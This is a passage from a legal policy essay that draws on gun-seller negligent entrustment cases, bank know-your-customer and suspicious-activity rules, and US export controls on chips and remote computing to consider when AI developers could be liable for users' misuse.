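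AI developers may struggle to connect a warning to the right customer. If a mother gives her son's full name but the developer knows its users only by email address, it may not be able to find his account. Identity checks would make the account easier to find, and would make it harder for the developer to deny that it had reason to know which account the warning concerned.

### Why manufacturers usually win

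The manufacturers of the rifle in *Soto* sold it to a distributor, which sold it to a Connecticut gun shop, which sold it to the gunman's mother in March 2010. In December 2012 the gunman used it to kill twenty-six people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in less than four and a half minutes. The estates of nine victims sued the manufacturers, the distributor and the shop.

The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected the entrustment claim under ordinary state law because none of the defendants had any reason to expect the mother to use the rifle dangerously. It therefore did not need to decide whether PLCAA's definition was stricter. The families proposed a broader test, requiring only that the rifle would foreseeably reach a dangerous user, however many people handled it first. The court declined to adopt it, noting that the families had cited no case allowing such a claim on so remote a connection.

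The court acknowledged that some states allow a claim when the seller has reason to believe a suitable buyer will pass the gun to a particular unsuitable person. An example is a parent buying a gun for a child who is standing in the shop. The court left open whether Connecticut would allow that claim, because no defendant knew anything about the gunman or had reason to think his mother would share the rifle with him.

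The families also relied on the official comment to § 308, which covers lending a thing to a member of a class "notoriously" unfit to use it. They said that gun buyers often share weapons with their families and that young men sometimes use assault rifles in mass shootings. The court agreed that some groups are unfit as a whole, such as young children and blind people in the case of cars. But very few gun buyers have sons who commit massacres, and accepting the families' theory would have made every sale of an assault rifle to a civilian negligent entrustment.

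An AI developer could cite this reasoning, as it could *Osborn*, when plaintiffs say it knew that a few users would commit crimes. A claim about children's use of a model would fit the class exception better, but the plaintiff would still need to show that children are generally unable to use the model safely.

The court did allow the families' claim about marketing to proceed, holding that Connecticut's unfair trade practices law could satisfy PLCAA's predicate exception. The families alleged that the defendants had violated that law by promoting the rifle for offensive combat, with pictures of soldiers on patrol and the slogan "Forces of opposition, bow down." They did not have to show that the defendants knew anything about the gunman, because the alleged wrong was the advertising itself, but they would still have had to prove that the advertising contributed to the shooting.

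The shop in *Soto* had sold the rifle to a known buyer, but *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001) involved a handgun that police never found and nobody could trace. A friend had shot and permanently disabled Stephen Fox with the gun, which had apparently been bought from the trunk of a car. Fox was one of several plaintiffs who accused handgun manufacturers of distributing their products so carelessly that they supplied an illegal market. A federal jury awarded him and his mother a total of $4 million against three manufacturers. The federal appeals court then asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether the manufacturers had owed any duty.

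The court held that the manufacturers did not owe the plaintiffs a duty. It reasoned that foreseeable harm does not by itself create a duty, that thousands of shooting victims might sue, and that many sales or even a theft could come between a manufacturer and a crime. The plaintiffs wanted manufacturers to stop supplying certain kinds of dealer, such as those who sell at unregulated gun shows. The court objected that this would also block many lawful sales, and that the plaintiffs had no evidence that particular groups of dealers supplied a disproportionate share of the illegal market.

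The plaintiffs had also suggested that manufacturers could identify corrupt dealers from the requests they receive when federal agents trace a gun. The court called this "neither feasible nor appropriate". Manufacturers were not told why agents wanted a trace or what the result was, and the plaintiffs' own law enforcement experts agreed that private investigations could disrupt criminal cases and endanger undercover officers. The court was also cautious about adding new duties because of existing federal licensing and background checks.

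But the court left open a claim against a manufacturer that knows, or has reason to know, that a particular distributor regularly makes substantial sales into the illegal market. It noted that 1.2 percent of dealers accounted for more than 57 percent of the crime guns traced to current dealers in 1998. Those figures did not show whether the dealers were careless or just sold a lot of guns, so they were not enough to create a duty. Suits that accuse a manufacturer of aiding and abetting such dealers rest on a different theory.

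A shop and a manufacturer therefore differ mostly in what each can know and control. The K-Mart clerk was dealing with one man and could refuse to sell to him. A gun manufacturer supplies a national market through dealers and does not normally meet the person who fires the gun.

An AI developer may serve as many people as a gun manufacturer, but when it offers chat accounts, it supplies each user directly and receives everything they type. In that respect it is more like a gun shop, and *Hamilton* gives it less protection. A developer that sells through an API is more like the manufacturer. *Hamilton* refers to an earlier New York case in which the court did not treat a BB gun manufacturer as knowing what its dealer knew about a customer. Similarly, a court might not treat a developer as knowing everything that an app company knows about its users. But if the developer learns that an app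 company repeatedly serves criminals, the case against it is close to the claim that *Hamilton* left open.

### Ammunition sold online

Lucky Gunner, an online ammunition retailer, has faced lawsuits over two mass shootings, with different results. The first followed the July 2012 attack on a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, that killed twelve people. About three weeks earlier, the gunman had bought more than 3,300 rounds from Lucky Gunner. He had also bought ammunition and other equipment from the Sportsman's Guide and tear gas grenades from another online seller. The parents of Jessica Ghawi, one of the people he killed, sued the online sellers, seeking changes to their business practices rather than damages.

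The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado dismissed *Phillips v. Lucky Gunner, LLC* in March 2015. The judge found that both PLCAA and Colorado law protected the ammunition sellers, and he also rejected the entrustment claim on its merits. The parents had said that the gunman bought everything "without any human interaction", so no seller had actual knowledge of his mental state or facts that revealed it. They accepted that ordinary tort law did not require sellers to investigate buyers, but argued that the law should develop a new standard for companies that sell dangerous goods entirely online. The judge declined to create one. According to the court's summary of *Phillips et al v. LuckyGunner, LLC et al* (2015), he also found Lucky Gunner and the Sportsman's Guide entitled to reasonable attorney fees from the parents.

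The judge also refused to combine what the different sellers knew. In hindsight, the purchases together might have suggested a planned crime, but no seller knew about the others' sales. The same problem could arise if someone splits a dangerous project between several AI services, because each company might see only an innocent-looking part. Under this reasoning, a court would assess each company's knowledge separately. A company that held all the relevant conversations in one account would have a weaker defence.

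The second lawsuit concerned the May 2018 shooting at Santa Fe High School in Texas, which killed ten people. The accused student was 17 when he bought more than 100 rounds from Lucky Gunner. Federal law prohibits minors from buying handgun ammunition and licensed gun companies from selling it to them (Insurance Journal, 2023). The families alleged that the company sold him the ammunition without verifying his age.

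Everytown Law's *Significant Settlement Reached Against Luckygunner for Ammunition Sold to a Minor* gives the plaintiffs' account of what followed. Everytown Law litigates for a gun control organisation and represented one of the families. A Texas judge refused to dismiss the case under PLCAA in March 2021, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to intervene in February 2022. Days before the Supreme Court's decision, Sandy Hook families had reached a $73 million settlement with a gun manufacturer. Lucky Gunner settled in February 2023 and agreed to maintain an age verification system that refuses any buyer who is under 21 or whose age it cannot verify. The other terms are confidential.

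How much the company gave up is disputed. Bearing Arms (2023), a publication that supports gun rights, said the company had conceded nothing because it already had an age verification system. The settlement sets no legal standard for other sellers. At the 2024 trial of the families' case against the student's parents, the jury found the parents not negligent but assigned some responsibility to Lucky Gunner, according to The Texas Tribune's *Jury finds parents of student accused in Santa Fe school shooting not negligent* (2024).

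Because a federal statute already made the buyer's age important, the Texas families, unlike Ghawi's parents, did not have to persuade a court to create a general duty to investigate customers. Similarly, a plaintiff who claims that an AI company should have checked users' identities would have a much stronger case if a statute prohibited supplying the service to a defined group.

### New York's "reasonable controls" law

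In 2021, New York enacted a statute to address the problem that *Hamilton* left unsolved. Section 898-b of its General Business Law prohibits members of the gun industry from knowingly or recklessly endangering public safety through unlawful or unreasonable sales and marketing. It also requires them to "establish and utilize reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent people from unlawfully possessing, using, marketing or selling their products in the state. According to Everytown Law's *Second Circuit Upholds New York's Landmark Gun Industry Accountability Law*, the state attorney general, city lawyers and injured people can sue under the statute.

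The second part imposes a much broader duty than negligent entrustment. A company must have controls before any particular customer gives it cause for concern, and the duty applies to manufacturers as well as shops. A similar statute for AI developers would let a plaintiff challenge a company's screening and monitoring without proving what it knew about a particular user. Courts would still have to decide which controls were reasonable.

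The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association, and fourteen of its members challenged the law before New York had enforced it against them. In July 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James*, upheld the dismissal of their challenge, reasoning that the law expressly regulates firearms and so falls within PLCAA's predicate exception. In its *Reply Brief* (2026) to the US Supreme Court, the foundation argued that this reading would let any state escape PLCAA by writing a general tort duty into a statute about guns. The objection is serious because Congress passed PLCAA largely to stop general negligence claims against the industry. But Congress also wrote an exception for violations of state statutes, and did not limit it to statutes with detailed rules.

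The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026, as the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner explains in *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way*. New York's law therefore remains in force, although the industry can still challenge particular uses of it. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the New York Attorney General stressed that the appeals court had decided only that PLCAA does not override the state law in every circumstance. According to Everytown Law's *Victory for Gun Safety*, survivors of a mass shooting in Buffalo have already sued under New York's law, and the attorney general has used it against sellers of ghost guns.

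Congress could still reverse the result. A June 2026 discussion draft in the U.S. Senate, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would override state laws that make the gun industry liable for criminal misuse of its products. It would also limit PLCAA's entrustment exception to harm caused by the person the seller supplied directly. A shop that sold a gun to a father, knowing he would give it to his dangerous son, could no longer face an entrustment claim if the son shot someone.

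## Banks: identity checks, monitoring and suspicious activity reports

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the main American law against money laundering, and its regulations specify how banks must identify customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions. Only the government can enforce these duties, so a person defrauded or abused by a bank's customer usually cannot win damages just because the bank neglected its duties under the Act. New York's gun law, by contrast, requires companies to have "reasonable controls", leaves the details open and lets injured people sue.

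### Opening an account

Suppose a woman opens a bank account for her small furniture import company. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Subpart B—Programs*, a bank must obtain an individual's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, such as a US taxpayer number or a foreign passport number, before opening an account. For her company, the bank collects all of these except a date of birth.

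The bank must then verify this information well enough to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It can inspect a passport or a company's registration papers, or compare the customer's answers with a credit agency's records. The bank can finish these checks within a reasonable time after opening the account, so the importer may already be moving money. It must have written procedures for how she can use the account in the meantime and when to close it if the checks fail. The bank must also check customers against government lists of suspected terrorists, and keep their identifying details for five years after the account closes.

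A bank may rely on another financial institution's identity checks only if doing so is reasonable, the other institution is federally regulated, and that institution agrees by contract to certify annually that it runs an anti-money-laundering programme. An AI developer that sells through a cloud reseller could ask for a similar certificate, although no regulator would enforce it.

Criminals can hide behind companies, so eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* requires banks to have procedures for identifying a company's beneficial owners, meaning each person who owns at least 25 percent of it and one person who runs it. Banks had to repeat this check every time the company opened another account until February 2026, when FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the Act, ended that requirement by order. According to Mayer Brown's *More is Not Always Better*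 (2026), a bank must still check the beneficial owners when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast reasonable doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it.

FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026 to make this change permanent. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains that the proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorisation when other risk factors justify it. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number from a beneficial owner in place of a Social Security number. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule affects about 5.46 million new company accounts a year at 14,554 institutions, according to a FinCEN estimate reported in an investor newsletter, Gayed's *FinCEN Just Moved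 to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (2026).

### Monitoring and reporting

The bank must also understand what the importer wants the account for, and use this to build a customer risk profile. FinCEN issued this requirement in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (Federal Register, 2016), and explained that the profile is a baseline for judging later transactions. It can be based on something as obvious as the type of account, and it need not include a risk rating. The bank might expect the importer to pay foreign factories and receive money from furniture shops. Large cash deposits followed by transfers to an unrelated company would not fit her profile.

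If the bank sees such transactions, it may have to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a report on transactions that total at least $5,000 when the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the Act's requirements. The duty also covers a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, if the bank has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

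"Reason to suspect" sounds like "reason to know" in § 390 of the Restatement. But a bank must also monitor its accounts, so it cannot avoid its reporting duty by choosing not to look for suspicious activity.

The bank must file its report within 30 days of first detecting the suspicious facts, or within 60 if it has not identified a suspect. In urgent cases, such as ongoing money laundering, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. For activity that continues, October 2025 guidance from the federal regulator of credit unions (NCUA, 2025) gives a timeline in which the bank files a follow-up report by day 150. The guidance also confirmed that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file. This saves work, but it can leave little evidence of why an employee dismissed an alert.

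The reporting rule does not itself require the bank to close the account, so the bank could report the importer several times and keep serving her. Under the negligent entrustment rule in *Casebolt*, however, a supplier who learns of a danger may have to end the entrustment. An AI developer that reported a dangerous user to the police but left the account open might still be liable.

In September 2026, the Treasury was considering raising the reporting thresholds and giving weight to how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

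### Secrecy and immunity

A bank that reports the importer must not tell her. It must keep the report's existence secret from everyone except the authorities, with narrow exceptions. It must also refuse to produce the report even under subpoena, so her victims cannot use it to prove what the bank suspected. The secrecy rule does not, however, cover the underlying transactions and documents.

In September 2026, five regulatory agencies clarified in a joint statement that a bank may ask a customer where money came from, or explain that it has restricted an account because of possible fraud, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The bank still may not reveal a suspicious activity report.

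Under 31 U.S.C. § 5318(g)(3), banks and their employees are immune from civil liability for reporting a customer and for not telling the customer about it. FinCEN (2010) explained in a rule on confidentiality that this immunity is meant to encourage reporting. Without immunity, a bank might worry that the importer would sue it for defamation if it reported her by mistake. Courts disagree about how far the protection goes, according to Money Laundering News' *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision* (2018). Willkie, a law firm, notes that some courts protect only reports made in good faith, although the statute's text looks absolute.

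The immunity provision covers the disclosure but does not mention a bank's decision to keep serving a customer it has reported. Victims who sue over that decision therefore face different obstacles.

### Why victims usually lose

Suppose the furniture company is really a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The investors find out that the bank ignored obvious warnings, and they sue it.

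The investors cannot sue under the Bank Secrecy Act, because courts have held that it creates no private right of action. A federal court in Ohio explained in an opinion on Justia that banks owe the duty to monitor and report suspicious activity to the US government. The investors could instead sue for ordinary negligence and argue that the Act shows what a careful bank would do. Bloomberg Law's *Bank Liability for Ponzi Schemes* describes plaintiffs trying this, and reports that without specific evidence, most courts do not consider it foreseeable that a particular customer will defraud an outsider.

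Many courts also hold that a bank owes no duty of care to people who are not its customers. Another Ohio decision called this "the prevailing rule", according to Money Laundering News' *The Courts Speak* (2017). North Carolina's Court of Appeals applied it to Morgan Stanley in a case that the law firm Parker Poe (2015) describes. Prosecutors had charged the head of a company that held people's real estate proceeds with running a ten-year check-kiting scheme between accounts at two institutions. The people who lost their money said Morgan Stanley had known about suspicious transfers for years but had neither stopped nor reported them. The court upheld the dismissal of their claims.

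In a larger case, the federal Eighth Circuit appeals court ruled for a bank that had served the alleged operators of a $193 million Ponzi scheme. The plaintiff was a receiver, someone a court appoints to recover money for the investors. Money Laundering News' *Alleged BSA Violations Do Not Support Civil Negligence Fraud Claims Again* (2019) reports that the bank won without a trial and that a majority of the judges confirmed that the Act does not set the standard of care for negligence. The ruling would help an AI developer argue that any regulatory screening duty Congress might create should not automatically give strangers a tort claim.

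A few courts, however, have required banks to take ordinary care to protect foreseeable victims who are not customers, as Girenkov notes in writing about investors whom Bernard Madoff defrauded. Girenkov's example is an Indiana case about identity fraud. A victim of identity fraud may be easier to foresee than a Ponzi investor, because the fraud typically uses the victim's own name.

Plaintiffs can avoid the duty problem by alleging that the bank aided and abetted the fraud, but they must then prove that it actually knew of the fraud, which is harder than meeting the "reason to know" test for negligent entrustment. In a New York case described in Riker Danzig's *New York Federal Court Holds Banks Were Not Liable for Ponzi Scheme*, a branch manager knew only that customers were asking her to do "atypical" things. The court dismissed the claim, saying that even a "forest of red flags" does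 not establish actual knowledge.

An AI developer sued by a stranger would probably cite the bank cases. The plaintiff could reply that those cases mostly concern lost money, whereas § 390 covers physical harm, for which courts have generally been more willing to recognize a duty of care. That reply seems good in a suit over a shooting but poor in one over AI-assisted fraud.

### The Epstein settlements

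Banks have paid large sums to victims of one customer, the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who died in 2019 while awaiting trial. The women who sued relied on the federal sex-trafficking statute, which lets victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture which that person knew or should have known was engaged in trafficking. The statute gave them a right to sue that the Bank Secrecy Act does not provide.

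JPMorgan settled with Jeffrey Epstein's victims for $290 million in 2023, and Deutsche Bank settled for $75 million. In October 2025, a Florida woman suing as Jane Doe filed a proposed class action against Bank of America, American Banker's *Bank of America settles lawsuit with Epstein victims* reports. She accused the bank of ignoring suspicious transactions. In January 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed several of her claims but allowed those alleging that the bank had knowingly benefited from Epstein's conduct and obstructed enforcement of the trafficking statute. The same month, he dismissed a separate suit against Bank of New York Mellon because the complaint did not sufficiently allege that the bank knew what Epstein was doing, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of America Agrees to Settle Claims It Aided Epstein* (2026).

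Bank of America agreed in March to pay $72.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and maintained that it "did not facilitate sex trafficking crimes", as Bloomberg Law's *BofA to Pay $72.5 Million to Settle Epstein Victim Lawsuit* (2026) reports. A lawyer for the plaintiff expected 60 to 75 people to be eligible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bank of America-Epstein Victims Deal Gets Preliminary Nod* (2026). That is roughly $1 million each before legal fees. Rakoff has since given final approval, as The Pulse of NH's *Judge approves Bank of America’s $72 million settlement with Epstein accusers* reports.

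No court decided what Bank of America had known, and the settlement does not bind other courts. But the January rulings suggest that, even under a statute that lets victims sue, whether a case survives can depend on specific allegations about what the bank knew of its customer's conduct.

### Results and costs

Banks and other financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to FinCEN. That figure measures how much institutions report, and most reports may never lead to an investigation. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. Among those that tracked follow-up, the median institution heard back from law enforcement on 4 percent of its reports.

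This probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. For its 2020 report *Anti-Money Laundering*, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72 percent of them had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The survey did not measure how many of those investigations would have failed without the reports.

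Reports can also reveal patterns that no single bank would see. Morrison Foerster summarises an analysis that FinCEN published in September 2026 of 33,904 reports linked to overseas investment scams. The reports described about $12.7 billion in transactions that institutions found suspicious, but this total gives little indication of how much money anyone recovered.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized or froze less than 1 percent of laundered criminal money, and probably about 0.2 percent. It compared recorded seizures with an estimate of all laundering, which can only be rough because laundering is concealed. The figure also leaves out any crime that the checks deterred.

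The Government Accountability Office found that compliance cost eleven American banks between about $14,000 and about $21 million each in 2018. This was about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to represent the industry, but the pattern is plausible because a small bank has fewer customers to spread the cost of software and staff across. A small AI company could face the same problem.

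The number of people the checks exclude is harder to estimate. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a banking regulator, found in its 2023 household survey that 4.2 percent of US households, about 5.6 million, had no bank account. The most common reason people gave was that they could not meet minimum balance requirements, so identity checks explain only part of that number.

### Failure at TD Bank

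TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges that included conspiracy to commit money laundering, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the US Department of Justice, the bank did not automatically monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The man who ran one of them deposited large amounts of cash and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

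The bank had kept its compliance budget flat while its business grew. Its software therefore missed most transactions, but some employees had seen enough in person to suspect laundering. Only the employees' knowledge would clearly count under a "reason to know" test. The gaps in the software would matter more if a court asked what the bank should have known.

Penalties do not always prevent further violations. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Act. An earlier action had already cost the firm $14.5 million.

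Regulators want to concentrate on serious failures like TD Bank's. Under an April 2026 proposal, FinCEN and the banking agencies would generally act against a bank with a properly established programme only for a "significant or systemic failure" in running it (Paul Weiss, *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*). Under the proposal, a programme can be effective without catching every misuse (JD Supra, *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*). The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July.

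A negligent entrustment claim instead concerns a single recipient, as in *Delana*, so an AI developer with a good overall screening programme could still be liable for how it handled one user.

### What AI developers could borrow

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, describes how AI companies could adapt banks' know-your-customer system for users of dangerous capabilities, including by building risk profiles and reporting suspicious activity to law enforcement. In its example, a genuine cybersecurity firm would be allowed to use AI to look for flaws in a bank's systems, but an unknown entity in North Korea would not.

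Identity checks would transfer fairly easily to AI developers, although a chat service would have to collect far more personal information than it needs to operate. Risk profiles could reduce this burden by letting a developer ask for little information from someone who wants help with recipes and much more from someone who wants working exploits.

Congress would have to pass a new law to protect AI developers that report suspicious users. The Bank Secrecy Act's immunity covers financial institutions, so an AI developer could not rely on it after mistakenly reporting a harmless user, such as a novelist. Congress would also have to choose an agency to receive the reports and decide whether to keep them secret from people who later sue. Secrecy would protect users from public accusations but make it harder for an injured person to prove what the developer had suspected.

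Monitoring is much harder to copy. A bank transaction has an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient, and software can easily tell whether it exceeds $5,000. Conversations have no such fields, and someone who describes a killing in detail may be planning one, writing a crime novel or recovering from having witnessed one. A chatbot user's usual behavior is also a weaker baseline than a bank customer's, because an importer's payments reflect her business, while one person may ask a chatbot about tax, chemistry and a divorce on the same afternoon.

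The 19 banks reviewed about 25 alerts for every report they filed, even with standard fields. An AI developer would probably have more false alarms, and its reviewers would read more intimate material. BlueDot Impact points out that some people use AI as a therapist, so linking their conversations to a verified identity could cause serious privacy harms.

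## Export control: red flags, cloud computing and remote access

Many American export rules depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer and the intended use, and official guidance explains when the exporter has to ask questions. Exporters have no general duty to collect identity details, as every bank does. Export control is therefore a closer model for negligent entrustment than banking is, although both leave enforcement to the government.

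The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Some exports need a licence because of the item, its destination or its buyer, regardless of what the exporter knows. Others need one only if the exporter knows about a forbidden use, such as making chemical weapons.

### What an exporter "knows"

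The export regulations define knowledge in 15 CFR 772.1, quoted by Export Law Blog, to include both certainty of a fact and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The government can infer that awareness from an exporter's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts". An exporter who suspects that a buyer is a front for a weapons programme, and avoids opening the email that would confirm it, may therefore have the knowledge required for a violation.

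In the export definition, "reason to know" means the same as knowledge. The definition depends on the exporter's own awareness, whereas the tort test depends on what a reasonable person would infer. The export standard is therefore more lenient toward someone who honestly failed to see the obvious.

BIS once proposed to bring the two closer together. Its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) would have added a "reasonable person" standard and replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". Exporters would have faced a stricter test but gained protection from liability (a safe harbour) if they took certain steps. The "high probability" wording was still in force two decades later.

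BIS has used the high-probability standard less than it could. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025), a Senate report of December 2024 criticised the agency for never imposing significant penalties on companies that knew a violation was highly probable. Michael Huneke, a lawyer at Hughes Hubbard, said that a recent penalty against the chipmaker Alpha and Omega did not rest on that theory either, but that its wording might preview cases that would. Past enforcement therefore gives little indication of how much suspicion counts as a high probability.

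### An order with two red flags

BIS explains how to act under this standard in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its "know your customer" guidance. An exporter should look for red flags, which are unusual circumstances suggesting that the goods may be going to the wrong user, use or country. If there are any, the exporter must inquire before going ahead. Otherwise, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate unless a specific rule requires it.

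Suppose an American manufacturer sells vacuum pumps that need no export licence for a certain country unless the seller knows they are for a weapons programme. A small textile trader there orders six. The order raises two red flags, because the trader has no obvious use for the pumps and declines the installation and training included in the price.

The manufacturer should hold the order and ask who will use the pumps, where and for what. The trader might reply that it is buying them for a sister company that freeze-dries fruit, and that the company's engineers already run the same model. If the sister company confirms this and the documents match, the answer explains both red flags and the manufacturer can ship. If the trader explained only what the pumps were for, the manufacturer still would not know why the trader had refused installation.

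The trader might instead say that the pumps are for resale and refuse to name the buyer. The manufacturer should then either drop the sale or send BIS everything it has learned, usually in a licence application, and wait for an answer. If it ships anyway and the pumps end up in a weapons programme, BIS can argue that the two unexplained flags gave the manufacturer knowledge.

This test falls between the two tort tests. Like "reason to know", it lets a supplier serve an unremarkable stranger without investigating. But once something looks wrong, the supplier has to find out more, and cannot defend itself by saying that the facts it had were ambiguous. Applied to AI, the test would let a developer open an account for someone who gives only an email address. If the user then claimed to run a bakery and asked for working code to break into a hospital's network, the developer would have to question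 the user or stop providing that kind of help.

### The warning against self-blinding

The guidance also tells exporters not to "self-blind", which means cutting off information that would normally reach them. For example, a company must not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning what they will use a product for. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability, and BIS will usually treat it as a reason for a harsher penalty.

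This partly solves a problem with the "reason to know" test in tort, which can reward a company for learning less. An AI developer that told its safety reviewers to stop opening flagged conversations, because reading them created legal risk, would be self-blinding much like the exporter. A developer that had never stored conversations, because its business customers wanted privacy, would be harder to criticise. The guidance protects the normal flow of information to a company, and a chatbot company partly decides what its normal flow is.

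Large companies can also fail to connect what different employees know. Export Law Blog, discussing charges against the company Amplifier Research, notes that the definition of knowledge does not explain whether a company knows everything each of its employees knows. The guidance is firmer, warning that an employee's knowledge can count as the company's and that failing to pass such information to responsible senior staff may itself be a form of self-blinding. But it also states that it does not change or interpret the regulations, so its warning carries less authority than the definition.

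Suppose some employees of an AI company close a dangerous account and others, unaware of the danger, reopen it. Under the export approach, the company could not easily use the second group's ignorance as an excuse if it had given the first group no way to pass on what they knew.

### Renting chips instead of shipping them

Export controls were designed for things that cross borders, and cloud computing lets a customer use a chip without receiving it. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip without a licence could therefore rent time on one in another country.

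In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to keep records, report high-risk customers and verify the identity of customers who use enough computing power to develop a frontier model. They argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a cloud company can limit a customer's computing power or cut it off at any time, while a chip seller loses control of the chips on delivery.

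The scheme depends on a threshold that the government would adjust as technology changed. Too low a threshold would make ordinary businesses prove who they were to run routine software, while too high a threshold would let a developer train a dangerous model unnoticed. A customer could also split the work between several providers, so the scheme needs someone who can compare reports, as FinCEN can for banks.

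In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer who opened an account, however little computing the customer wanted, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The required details included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses they connected from. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

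The proposal applied to foreign customers, but a provider would have to ask every customer to find out which ones are foreign. Commerce had not finalized it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the AI training reports. The identity checks were based on an earlier order, which Trump had signed in January 2021 and which the revocation did not affect.

In the same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the export of model weights. The weight control covered only certain advanced models and did not apply to open-weight models.

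Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that, under the rule, a cloud provider could in some cases be aiding and abetting a violation when a customer exported a model trained on the provider's computers. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to do this and, if necessary, apply for a licence. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

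BIS took a different approach in January 2026, when it set conditions for licensing some chip exports to China. The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users based in, or with a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Because customer screening is a condition of the licence, BIS can judge an exporter's arrangements before any chips leave the country.

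### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The general gap for rented computing narrowed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment on it, until 19 January 2027. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. BIS said in its announcement that the rule is meant to align controls on remote access with the existing controls on shipping chips.

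The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

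Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined computing power. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates 790,000,000 units with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, or about 15,800 units each. At that rate, the threshold is about 760 chips.

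If a data centre company in the Gulf rents 500 of these chips to the local subsidiary of a Chinese firm, the total is 7.9 million units, which is below the threshold. Suppose the subsidiary then rents 300 more at the company's second site. If the two sites share work and copy data between them as a single system, the chips at both sites count together under the rule, and the total of about 12.6 million units requires a licence. The subsidiary's local registration makes no difference, because its ultimate parent is in China.

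The data centre company would therefore have to find out who owns its customers. BIS expects chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership. This is more demanding than the general guidance, which lets an exporter rely on what a customer says if there are no red flags. But liability still depends on knowledge, so a company that investigated ownership properly and was deceived would have a much better defence than one that never asked.

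The duty also continues after delivery. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later starts providing computing above the rule's threshold to a Chinese-owned company, even if it had no part in the original export. This resembles the duty in *Casebolt* to end an entrustment after learning of a new danger. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. The law firm considers the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind open to challenge.

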